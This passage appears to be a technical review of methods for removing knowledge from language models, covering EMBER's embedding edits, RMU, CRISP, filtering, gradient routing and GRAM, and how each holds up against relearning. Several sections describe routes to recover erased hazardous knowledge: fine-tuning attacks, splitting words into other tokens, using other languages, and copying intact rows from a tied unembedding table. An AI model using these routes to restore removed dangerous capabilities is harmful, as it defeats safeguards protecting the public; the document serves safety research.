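1. Collect tokens. Take 300 sentences from Wikipedia pages about the concept and 300 neutral sentences from English Wikipedia. Label each token "concept", "neutral" or "both", depending on where it appears.
2. Factorize the embeddings. Put the embeddings of these tokens into a matrix $E_*$, with one row per token, and approximate it as

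$$E_*^{T} \approx ZY$$

Each column $\mathbf{z}_i$ of $Z$ is a direction in the embedding space, called a feature, and $Y_{i,t}$ is the amount of feature $i$ in token $t$. The algorithm improves $Z$ and $Y$ in turn. For each feature, it keeps only the largest 1% of the amounts and sets the rest to zero, so each feature is present in only a small group of tokens. $Z$ has 100 features for Gemma and 200 for Llama.

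3. Select the concept's features. With $T_C$ for the tokens labelled "concept" and $T_N$ for those labelled "neutral", compute

$$\rho_i = \frac{\text{average of } |Y_{i,t}| \text{ over } T_C}{\text{average of } |Y_{i,t}| \text{ over } T_N}$$

The researchers keep the features with a ratio above 2. A language model then describes each feature's tokens without being given the target concept. In a separate step, it judges whether the description fits the concept. If the model were given the concept from the start, it might too readily link a general word like "magic" to Harry Potter.

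4. Subtract the selected features $F_C$ from the embedding $\mathbf{e}_t$ of each "concept" token that contains any of them:

$$\mathbf{e}_t \leftarrow \mathbf{e}_t - \delta \sum_{i \in F_C} Y_{i,t}\,\mathbf{z}_i$$

Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose that embeddings have only two numbers and that the factorization has found the feature $\mathbf{z} = (0, 1)$. Its amounts are 0.9 in "Hogwarts", 0.6 in "Hermione" and 0 in "owls", an average of 0.5. Of four neutral tokens, only "castle" contains the feature, with an amount of 0.4, so their average is 0.1. The ratio is 5, and the feature passes. If the row for "Hermione" is (0.8, 0.6), the edit gives

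$$(0.8,\ 0.6) - \delta \times 0.6 \times (0,\ 1) = (0.8,\ 0.6 - 0.6\,\delta)$$

With $\delta = 1$, the row becomes (0.8, 0), which removes the feature and leaves the rest unchanged. With $\delta = 50$, it becomes (0.8, −29.4), so the feature is still present but reversed and 49 times as strong.

Suslik and colleagues tried strengths from 0.5 to 200 for each concept, and erasure improved quickly up to about 50. They found on average 1.7 suitable features per concept in Gemma and 2.6 in Llama. EMBER changed at most 86 tokens for any concept in Gemma and 174 in Llama, and it took less than 20 seconds per concept.

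### Editing only the embeddings

Suslik and colleagues tested EMBER on 18 concepts, including Harry Potter, baseball, the Second World War, heroin and uranium, with 50 test questions for each. They compared it with two simpler edits to the same rows. One replaces each row with the vocabulary's average row. The other adds random noise, scaled for each token to the size of EMBER's edit. The table gives the remaining accuracy, in percent, on questions about the concept.

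| Edit | Gemma, multiple choice | Gemma, open questions | Llama, multiple choice | Llama, open questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3 | 52.3 | 84.4 | 67.1 |
| EMBER | 49.4 | 25.3 | 45.8 | 35.8 |
| Average row | 62.8 | 29.6 | 69.6 | 40.9 |
| Noise | 62.2 | 30.7 | 76.9 | 47.4 |

EMBER removed concepts with little damage to neighbouring topics. Accuracy on those topics fell from 92.4% to 85.4% in Llama and from 89.2% to 86.4% in Gemma.

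Suslik and colleagues conclude that EMBER removes the part of each row that is specific to the concept, because it outperforms the simpler edits. However, replacing each row with the average row erases more than EMBER in one respect, because it deletes everything that distinguishes one edited token from another, including any facts the row held and any pattern that served as a key. Llama still answered 69.6% of the multiple-choice questions correctly after this edit, presumably by using the other words in the question and the options.

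Deleting the content of the rows therefore lowered Llama's score by 14.8 points, while EMBER lowered it by 38.6. Since there was nothing more to delete, the other 23.8 points must come from something that EMBER adds to the rows, and the obvious candidate is the reversed feature that a large $\delta$ produces. On open questions, which have no options to read, substituting the average row produced most of EMBER's effect (26.2 of 31.3 points in Llama).

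A strength $\delta$ above 1 could make sense if the factorization underestimates how much of a feature a row contains. If the estimate is half the true amount, $\delta = 2$ removes all of the feature. By the same reasoning, $\delta = 50$ would be justified only if the estimate were 2% of the true amount.

At that strength, the subtracted vector is longer than the original row wherever the feature makes up more than 2% of the row's length. In the example, the usual rescaling in later layers would shrink the part of "Hermione" that EMBER was supposed to preserve from 0.8 to about 0.03. The result looks a lot like the "junk" that RMU adds to hazardous text, except that it enters with the embeddings.

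The number of features also limits what EMBER could have removed. For Harry Potter it found one feature in each model, which in Gemma was a cluster of names such as "Hogwarts", "Dumbledore" and "Voldemort". EMBER therefore subtracts the same vector from all of these tokens and varies only the amount. A single number per token can't hold all the facts in the test, such as Harry's middle name (James). It can hold something like "this word belongs to Harry Potter", perhaps with a few associations that all the names share.

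That is still a kind of knowledge, and it fits the clusters that Grindrod and Grindrod found in RoBERTa. Later layers would also need it to look up the rest. If the embedding works as a lookup key, damaging it should produce most of what the embedding-only experiment found.

Large disturbances do not all have the same effect. Suslik and colleagues also trained sparse autoencoders on the embedding matrix to find features. For Harry Potter and baseball in Llama, the autoencoder found three or four features per concept, but subtracting them left accuracy unchanged at every strength. The direction of the disturbance clearly matters, but it would matter whether the row holds facts or only a key, because later layers also read a key along particular directions. Random noise barely overlaps with those directions in a space of thousands of dimensions, which may be why it did so little in Llama.

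### Adding EMBER to edits of MLP layers

Suslik and colleagues designed EMBER mainly to be added to other methods. They combined it with RMU, CRISP, and their own new method, SNMF. SNMF applies a similar factorization to neuron activity in each MLP layer and removes the concept's directions from both $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$. The table gives accuracy on the concept without and with EMBER, in percent.

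| MLP method | Gemma, multiple choice | Gemma, open questions | Llama, multiple choice | Llama, open questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNMF | 43.7 → 37.7 | 12.9 → 9.7 | 43.8 → 29.1 | 10.7 → 6.7 |
| CRISP | 32.9 → 29.2 | 2.1 → 10.1 | 36.9 → 26.9 | 4.8 → 10.8 |
| RMU | 43.4 → 29.9 | 7.3 → 12.0 | 22.8 → 22.2 | 4.2 → 8.1 |

Multiple-choice accuracy fell in every case, though only slightly for RMU on Llama, where it was already below the 25% expected from guessing. On open questions, EMBER made erasure worse for both CRISP and RMU.

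The likely reason is that the researchers searched again for the best settings of CRISP and RMU after adding EMBER, and judged each candidate by a score that also rewards accuracy on other topics. Because EMBER did some of the erasing, the search could select gentler changes to the MLP layers. CRISP alone had cut Gemma's accuracy on open questions about neighbouring topics from 81.9% to 41.9%, so its very low score on the concept partly reflected general damage. With EMBER added, accuracy on neighbouring topics was 69.1%.

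When Suslik and colleagues instead chose settings based on open questions, using eight of the concepts, EMBER improved CRISP and SNMF on open questions in both models. It still made RMU worse, raising the remaining accuracy from 3.5% to 15.2% in Llama and from 5.8% to 11.5% in Gemma.

In the work on SNMF, removing the concept's directions from $W_{\text{in}}$, which holds the keys that match inputs, tended to erase more than removing them from $W_{\text{out}}$, which holds the values. Suslik and colleagues edited both matrices because changing only $W_{\text{in}}$ would block access to the values but leave them in the model. The same concern applies to their embedding edits, which change the inputs that the keys have to match.

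### Why less knowledge returned after relearning

The most impressive results come from the relearning test. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues, 2025) introduced the procedure used to produce the training text, which gathers text about each concept and drops any passage that contains an answer to a test question. This prevents the model from simply learning the answers during the test.

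In Llama, adding EMBER cut accuracy after relearning from 70% to 47% for RMU and from 76% to 52% for CRISP. In Gemma, it cut accuracy from 56% to 47% for RMU and from 55% to 42% for CRISP. SNMF with EMBER reached 35% in Llama, the lowest in either model. Guessing would give 25%. After relearning, Llama had 76% of its original advantage over guessing with RMU alone, 37% with RMU and EMBER, and 17% with SNMF and EMBER.

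The comparison for RMU on Llama is the cleanest, because accuracy before relearning was almost the same with and without EMBER. The difference after relearning is also much too large to be due to chance. When Suslik and colleagues repeated the experiment with five random seeds on five of the concepts, RMU's accuracy after relearning varied by only a few points between seeds. The table shows average accuracy before and after relearning, in percent.

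| Method | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 44.8 → 58.9 | 23.0 → 67.9 |
| CRISP | 39.4 → 62.6 | 32.6 → 74.2 |
| SNMF | 48.1 → 54.1 | 45.0 → 54.2 |
| EMBER | 52.1 → 57.4 | 40.8 → 52.6 |
| RMU with EMBER | 31.8 → 51.8 | 22.7 → 44.8 |
| CRISP with EMBER | 26.9 → 47.5 | 26.1 → 50.2 |
| SNMF with EMBER | 40.1 → 47.0 | 31.9 → 40.8 |

SNMF doesn't edit embeddings, but after relearning, Llama's accuracy was close to its level with EMBER and well below its level with RMU or CRISP. So resistance to relearning doesn't depend on editing embeddings. An earlier study by Gur-Arieh and colleagues supports this. Their method, PISCES, edits only MLP weights, and after relearning Llama regained 65.4% of its original accuracy, compared with 93.2% for RMU. They named the restriction to MLP layers as a limitation, but they were referring to the omission of attention heads, not embeddings.

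PISCES, SNMF and EMBER subtract directions from the weights in a single edit, while RMU and CRISP make their changes through many small training steps. Suslik and colleagues suggest that direct edits are harder to reverse.

In Llama, RMU with EMBER also ended only 8 points below EMBER alone after relearning, and CRISP with EMBER only 2 points below. Relearning seems to have undone much of what RMU and CRISP contributed, leaving mostly EMBER's effect. It doesn't look as if facts from the embeddings had been helping to restore the MLP layers, although these results don't rule that out.

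If the researchers had frozen the embeddings, EMBER's resistance to relearning would have been close to guaranteed. But they describe the procedure as full fine-tuning, which normally updates every weight, so relearning could presumably change the edited rows. Even so, it had little opportunity to move them far, because training made only two passes over a small set of paragraphs, in batches of eight, with a learning rate of 0.00005.

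The optimizers usually used to train language models change each weight by about the learning rate at each step. If EMBER has shifted one number in a token's row by 0.1, moving it back would take about 2,000 steps in the same direction, or two passes over 8,000 paragraphs, and the token would have to keep appearing in the text. RMU makes its changes with learning rates between 0.00001 and 0.0003, so relearning can reverse them with steps of a similar size.

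Recovery levelled off by the second pass for RMU and CRISP in Gemma, so the test was probably long enough for those methods. It may have been too short for rows that EMBER had moved much further. Later layers can also adapt to the changed rows, which might be quicker than moving them back, but the model would have to learn this for each feature. A test with a higher learning rate and more text would show whether the facts were gone or only needed more training to recover. Either way, EMBER helps a developer who wants to make recovery harder.

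### What happens to the edited words

A concept's words also have other uses, which erasing the concept could damage. To check for this, Suslik and colleagues took each edited token and had a language model write a prompt that used it in an unrelated context. They then had a language model compare the replies from before and after erasure.

After Valentine's Day was erased from Llama with SNMF and EMBER, the model still described the scent of a rose correctly. When asked to define romance, it wrote about a style of music instead of a feeling. Its reply to a request for a romantic film started sensibly and then began to repeat itself. Across all concepts, incoherent replies were most common for tokens that appear often in the concept's Wikipedia article but seldom in other articles. Methods that don't change the embeddings showed the same pattern, so EMBER isn't the only cause.

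Some of the failures suggest that the model could no longer identify the word. Asked "Who is Hermione?" after erasure with SNMF and EMBER, Gemma replied that "Who is" was a very general question and asked for more context. After a separate erasure with CRISP and EMBER, it answered a question about the concept of a ghost by explaining the letter "A". A model that had lost the facts about Hermione but could still identify her name would more likely have asked which Hermione was meant, or invented an answer. We would expect replies like these if the row had stopped working as a key, but two examples don't show how often this happens.

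The result for Prince Harry is more encouraging. After EMBER erased Harry Potter from Gemma, the model still identified Prince Harry, even though EMBER had edited the token "Harry". Suslik and colleagues see this as evidence that the edit targets the concept rather than the word, but "Prince" may have been enough to identify him.

EMBER sometimes edits words that have little to do with the concept, because it treats any token that appears in the 300 concept sentences but not in the 300 neutral ones as a "concept" token. It edited "internet" when removing the COVID-19 pandemic and "prom" when removing ancient Rome. The general test of writing quality showed little harm, with scores falling by at most 0.05 from about 1.95, but few of its prompts are likely to contain an edited token.

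### Routes around the edited rows

EMBER changes only tokens that appear in English text about the concept. Many names are the same in other languages, so editing "Hermione" would affect French prompts too. But Hogwarts is "Poudlard" in the French translation, and the tokens in that name would keep their original rows.

An attacker can also avoid an edited row without changing languages, by splitting the same text into different tokens. Baser and colleagues did this, but they did not test EMBER. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) reports that models can rebuild a word internally from tokens for its separate characters. A model can therefore reach what its later layers store about a word without using that word's own row.

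This suggests a direct test of where the facts are. Researchers could apply EMBER alone, then ask the original and edited models the same questions about "the boy wizard with a scar on his forehead", after checking that no edited token appears in the questions or the options. If the edited model did as well as the original, the facts would still be in the layers above. If it did much worse, the edited rows must have supplied something that the description couldn't replace. Testing the original model is necessary because the description may be too vague even without the edit.

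Another gap is that EMBER doesn't edit the unembedding matrix. Suslik and colleagues left it alone because small changes to it badly damaged the text that models wrote. Gemma's embeddings are tied, so the erased model needs two tables, an edited one for reading tokens in and an intact one for scoring them. Anyone with the weights could copy the original rows from the intact table into the edited one and undo EMBER completely. Copying wouldn't work for Llama, which learned two different tables. An attacker could still use the unedited tokens to fit a map from output rows to input rows and estimate the original values of the edited rows, but whether the estimate would be good enough is an open question.

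The method also depends on finding a suitable feature. All 18 concepts are well known, and Suslik and colleagues acknowledge that narrow or rare ones may not have a usable feature in the embeddings. Erasure was also less effective with more features. On eight concepts in Llama, accuracy after erasure was 28% with 200 features and 54% with 400, possibly because the factorization split the concept into pieces that the selection step missed. Nobody outside the original group appears to have replicated the results yet, and the tests cover only two small models.

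### Similar edits in other kinds of models

Two other groups have made permanent changes to token embeddings in models that don't generate text. In *Parameter-Efficient Token Embedding Editing for Clinical Class-Level Unlearning*, Ait Hou, Borad and colleagues (2026) worked with classifiers that predict disease categories from hospital notes. To remove one category, they picked the tokens most strongly associated with it. They then trained only those tokens' embedding rows and the classifier's final layer, which together make up 0.19% of the weights.

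Ait Hou and colleagues measured forgetting with the F1 score, which combines how many cases the classifier finds with how often its predictions are right. The score fell to 0.0004 for the removed category, where 0 means no correct predictions. Training the embedding rows without the final layer left it at 0.276, so changing the embeddings alone was not enough. The final layer can easily bring the score to zero by lowering its output for that disease on every note, even if the layers below still detect the disease. The researchers said they aimed to change the classifier's behaviour, not to erase every trace of the data.

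He, Zhang and Zhao (2024) edited an image generator's default assumptions in *Implicit Priors Editing in Stable Diffusion via Targeted Token Adjustment*. They trained the embedding row for "bear" until the model's text encoder gave nearly the same output for "bear" as for "polar bear", and the generator then drew polar bears. The edit changes 768 numbers in the smaller of their two models.

They also trained a probe on the rows for 200 objects that are typically red or yellow, such as apples and lemons. It predicted the colour correctly 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so these rows contain some information about the objects' appearance. The edit works more like changing a lookup key, because the model's knowledge of what polar bears look like is stored in other weights. Restoring the original row restores the model's original behaviour on polar bears.

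### Knowledge that consists of procedures

Suslik and colleagues present EMBER partly as a way to remove dangerous knowledge, but they did not test it on WMDP. Their concepts include heroin and uranium, with questions drawn from Wikipedia pages. These questions measure whether a model knows about a substance, not whether it could help someone produce it.

EMBER would probably be less effective at removing procedures. A laboratory protocol consists mostly of words such as "incubate", "dilute" and "centrifuge", and its danger comes from how the steps fit together. No embedding row represents the order of the steps or the reason for choosing one temperature over another. Even if a pathogen's name has a distinctive row, a user can describe the organism without naming it.

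The choice of neutral text is also a problem. If it comes from general Wikipedia articles, "centrifuge" may well appear only in the hazardous text, and EMBER could then edit its row and disrupt answers to harmless questions about blood tests. A developer could use ordinary biology papers instead, but then "centrifuge" would appear in both sets and EMBER would not edit it. EMBER would edit only the few words that are unique to dangerous work. Those edits might make some questions harder to ask, but a user who already knows the right names, or can describe what they mean, would still have access to most of the procedure.

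## Models trained so that the knowledge is absent or removable

A relearning test is hard to interpret on its own because the new text may itself teach the model the answers. Researchers can control for this by using the same text to train a model that was never trained on the subject. If the unlearned model learns no faster than that model, it has kept little that helps it relearn the subject.

A model can retain knowledge even when its answers match those of a model that was never trained on it. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one model of 100 million parameters on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, and another on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the other's output probabilities on both languages until the two were almost identical. Judged only by its answers, the bilingual model had forgotten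 Korean. But when they trained both models on Korean, it learned the language much faster than the English-only model did. They found the same with multiplication and division.

The embeddings may explain part of this head start. English text contains few Korean characters, so the English-only model's embedding rows for them were barely trained. This explanation fits arithmetic less well, because both models had learned addition and had trained rows for the digits. Most of the head start in arithmetic probably came from other weights.

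### Leaving out documents

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text about potentially dangerous biology. Their full filter has two stages:

1. A language model lists key terms from 24,453 documents that accompany the WMDP biology questions. Any training document with fewer than two of these terms stays in, which covers about 92% of the main training data.
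2. A small classifier reads the other documents and removes those it rates as hazardous.

The "strong" filter skips the classifier and removes every document that has two or more listed terms. The "weak" filter does the same for most of training, but uses the classifier for the last 50 billion tokens, where it removes 5% of documents instead of 9%. Running both stages takes less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

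The filtered models scored at chance on WMDP biology questions when they judged each answer without seeing a list of options. With the options listed, they scored below the unfiltered model but above models treated with circuit breaking, which scrambles internal vectors on hazardous text, as RMU does. Filtering did not noticeably hurt performance on unrelated subjects.

Filtering had a much clearer advantage under attack. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on biology papers for 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens, and the filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added afterwards. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid the block imposed by circuit breaking, but it had no such effect on the filtered models because unrelated text can't supply facts that a model never learned.

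A filtered model can still use hazardous information that a user puts in the prompt. None of the defences tested withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplying documents in the prompt.

A filtered model's embedding matrix is trained on the text that remains after filtering. A document that mentions "pathogen" but no other listed term stays in the data, so the row for "pathogen" can still encode the word's ordinary meaning from text such as handwashing advice. These models can therefore have well-trained rows for many words related to hazardous work and still contain little knowledge of the work itself.

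### Leaving out single tokens

Removing whole documents also discards harmless text, and it can miss a dangerous sentence in an otherwise harmless document. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and tried to remove medical knowledge, as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge, while preserving knowledge of biology.

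For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering reduced biology ability less than document filtering did. The largest token-filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. The largest token-filtered models also scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions and resisted fine-tuning about ten times as well as a model treated with a leading unlearning method.

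Rathi and Radford tried two versions, which treat the embeddings differently. Suppose the training text is "She took ibuprofen and her headache went away", and the filter marks "ibuprofen":

- **Loss masking** leaves the word in place but doesn't train the model to predict it. The model still uses it as context for "headache", so its input row can learn that ibuprofen has something to do with headaches.
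- **Removal** replaces the word with a special hidden token, so its own input row learns nothing from this sentence.

The 7,000 figure comes from removal. Comparing how fast the two versions relearn medicine would give some idea of what the input rows contribute, although with loss masking the attention and MLP layers also process the word.

### Sending knowledge to weights that can be deleted

Filtering a subject out of the training data produces a model that nobody can use for legitimate work on that subject. It also fails when the filter misses much of the relevant text. With gradient routing, developers train on all the text but try to confine what the model learns about one subject to weights they can later delete.

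During training, a model computes a gradient, which gives the direction in which to adjust each weight to reduce the error. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, block parts of this signal. If $a$ is a layer's output and $m$ is a mask of ones and zeros, they replace the output with

$$x = m \odot a + (1-m) \odot \text{stop}(a)$$

The function "stop" leaves the numbers unchanged but blocks the gradient from passing back through them. Since $x$ equals $a$, the model makes the same prediction as before, but only the parts with a mask value of 1 pass back a gradient.

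In one experiment on a language model, Cloud and colleagues routed the gradients for the token "California" to a single dimension of the residual stream across 13 middle layers. After training, the rows of the unembedding matrix that best matched this dimension included those for "California", "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although the researchers had routed only "California". They call this effect absorption. Once some weights specialize in a subject, they also help to predict related text, which reduces the training signal for other weights to learn the subject.

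Absorption makes the method useful when labels are incomplete. In a small model trained on children's stories, the researchers added extra neurons, routed gradients from stories about forests to them, and then deleted them. When only some of the forest stories were labelled, this removed the subject better than filtering did, but did more damage to performance on other stories. When all of them were labelled, filtering resisted retraining best, and routing did no better than RMU after correcting for general damage. The researchers routed gradients only in chosen layers, so the embeddings and other shared weights could still learn from forest stories, and any of these may have helped the model to recover.

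### Keeping the subject out of the embeddings

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, introduced a stricter version called selective gradient masking (SGTM). In their main test, they trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to remove. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons for biology. Labelled biology articles could change only these reserved weights. The model trained on some of the other articles with the reserved weights switched off, so that it would work without them. The rest of the articles could change all the weights, because a realistic classifier would be unsure about many articles.

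The model's single, tied embedding matrix is among the weights to keep, so articles labelled as biology never changed it. Articles on medicine and chemistry did change it, and they contain a good deal of biology.

After deleting the reserved weights, Shilov and colleagues trained the model on a mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology text as well as an ordinary model. This took 92 million tokens of biology text. A model trained without the biology articles needed 85 million, and one trained without the biology, medicine, chemistry and earth science articles needed 92 million. A model treated with RMU, which changed three MLP layers, needed only 13 million.

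SGTM had left the model slightly worse at general text, which could slow relearning for reasons unrelated to biology. When the researchers accounted for this by comparing it with less-trained filtered models, SGTM still resisted relearning about as well as the weaker filter. The SGTM model's error on biology fell faster at first, so some of the removal may have been superficial. The embeddings are an unlikely cause, since training on labelled biology articles hadn't changed them.

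In two other experiments, data on the removed subject also trained the embeddings. In one, a model learned English and Spanish stories, and both languages trained the embedding matrix because many Spanish tokens never appear in English. After the researchers deleted the weights reserved for Spanish, the model was almost as bad at Spanish as one that had never seen any. The trained Spanish embeddings were evidently of little use without the weights trained to process them. However, the experiment measured only the model's performance immediately after deletion, not how fast it relearned Spanish.

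The other experiment returned to biology and allowed updates to the embeddings as well as the MLP output matrices. After deletion, the model predicted biology as well as an ordinary model trained with 12% of the computation, compared with 5% for filtering. It may have kept slightly more biology, but the researchers also reserved four times as many neurons and changed how they sampled the other articles, so we can't tell how much of any difference came from the embeddings.

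### GRAM

In July 2026 the company AE Studio, working with Anthropic, published a method that handles several subjects at once. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, call it GRAM, for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. Beside the main MLP in each layer, they add a small extra MLP for each sensitive subject. The layer's output is

$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\, E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

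where $E_1$ is the main MLP, which is always on, and $m_i$ is 1 or 0 depending on whether module $i$ is on. Training works as follows:

1. For general text, the model always updates its shared weights. Sometimes it also switches on and updates a randomly chosen module, so that the shared weights work well with or without one.
2. For text on a sensitive subject, the model switches on that subject's module and always updates it. It updates the shared weights only some of the time.
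3. After training, developers delete or switch off the modules that a particular user shouldn't have. Four modules give 16 possible combinations.

The shared weights include the input embeddings, the unembedding matrix and all the attention heads. In the main experiments of Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, they learned from half of the batches of sensitive text, and in the experiments with children's stories, they learned from 30%. In the paper's simplified description, these weights are frozen while the model learns from such text.

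The results use a "compute ratio", where 0.77 means that a model predicts a given kind of text as well as an ordinary model did 77% of the way through its training. For the stories, the attack was brief fine-tuning on 128 excerpts from each removed topic. MaxEnt is an unlearning method that trains a finished model to give uncertain predictions on the text to be forgotten.

| Method | Other stories | Removed topics | Removed topics after attack |
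|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM, shared weights learn from 30% of batches | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| GRAM, shared weights learn from none | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| GRAM, shared weights learn from all | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

At 30%, GRAM was about as resistant to the attack as filtering. When the shared weights learned from every batch, nearly all the ability was available after the attack, but most of it was already available before it. The attack added 0.08 or 0.09 in every version of GRAM and after filtering, compared with 0.14 after MaxEnt. So knowledge that leaks into GRAM's shared weights seems to be mostly accessible without an attack, while more of the knowledge that remains after MaxEnt is accessible only with one.

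Roland and colleagues found a similar pattern in an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. GRAM resisted fine-tuning about as well as filtering did, while fine-tuning reversed most of what MaxEnt had done. In a smaller model trained with half of the labels removed, GRAM's ratio on the removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering, which had let the unlabelled text through. When all the labels were present, small adapters (LoRA) added to a filtered model did about as well as GRAM.

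GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and both methods became more resistant to attack as the models grew. Some of that trend comes from the test, because the attack always used about 0.5 million tokens per subject. That is over a fifth of the smallest model's training data on each subject but only about 0.2% of the largest model's. Roland and colleagues also note in their summary that the larger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its production models.

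*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method, developed at about the same time, that isolates individual sources instead of broad subjects. A model trained this way averaged 56.0% on four general tests, against 55.5% for an ordinary model. According to Roland and colleagues, the method doesn't restrict what the shared weights learn from text that developers may later want to remove. Those weights presumably include the embeddings.

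### Copying an unlearned model into a new one

All these methods require developers to plan the removal before training, but distillation can start from a model that has already learned the hazardous material. In distillation, a new "student" model learns to imitate an existing "teacher". Lee and colleagues first applied an ordinary unlearning method to the teacher, then trained a student with random starting weights to match its output probabilities. The student relearned Korean or multiplication much more slowly than the teacher did, and in some cases almost as slowly as a filtered model.

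The student's embedding matrix starts random, like its other weights, and the student learns only from the teacher's predictions. If those predictions are useless on Korean, the student has little to learn from them, whatever the teacher's embeddings still contain. The same is true of the teacher's attention heads and MLP layers, so the slower relearning doesn't show which part of the teacher had kept the knowledge.

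Training a student from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging a copy of the teacher and repairing it by distillation. They call this UNDO. The student's starting weights are

$$\theta_{\text{student}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{teacher}} + \alpha\beta N$$

where $N$ is random noise. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, each weight keeps 40% of its old value and gains a little noise. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a filtered model with 60–80% of the computation.

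If the formula covers every weight, an UNDO student starts with a weakened copy of the teacher's embeddings. Shrinking a row doesn't change its direction, so some of the row's content could survive unless the noise or later training overwrites it.

### Do shared embeddings speed up recovery?

GRAM provides the best evidence here, because its embeddings learned from some of the removed text and those of the filtered models did not. During relearning, GRAM recovered only about as much as the filtered models, so the text probably left little in its embeddings that sped up relearning. The same is probably true of its attention heads and main MLP layers, which learned from the same batches.

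This may not hold for embeddings in general. The filtered models' embedding rows had learned from general text that uses many of the same words, so the comparison can only detect what the removed text added. GRAM's embeddings were also trained on at most half of that text. The version whose embeddings were trained on all of it recovered almost completely, though any of its shared weights could be responsible.

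The attacks were short. The compute ratio also averages over every token in a text, so a few facts that came back quickly would hardly change it, even if they were the important ones.

The most serious problem is that information in an embedding row may help only if later layers can use it. Deleting a GRAM module removes the weights that had specialized in the subject, and what remains in the rows may be as useless as the Spanish rows were. RMU leaves most of the later layers in place, so the same rows could speed up recovery considerably. GRAM's results therefore don't contradict the finding by Suslik and colleagues that less knowledge returned when they also edited embeddings.

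Distillation could separate these possibilities. Researchers could start two students from the same random weights, but give one the old model's embedding matrix and freeze it during distillation. If that student relearned the removed subject faster, the old embeddings would be helping even without the old layers. To test whether they help when those layers survive, researchers could keep the old attention and MLP layers and replace only the embeddings with rows from a filtered model. They would first have to retrain the new rows on harmless text so that the old layers could use them.
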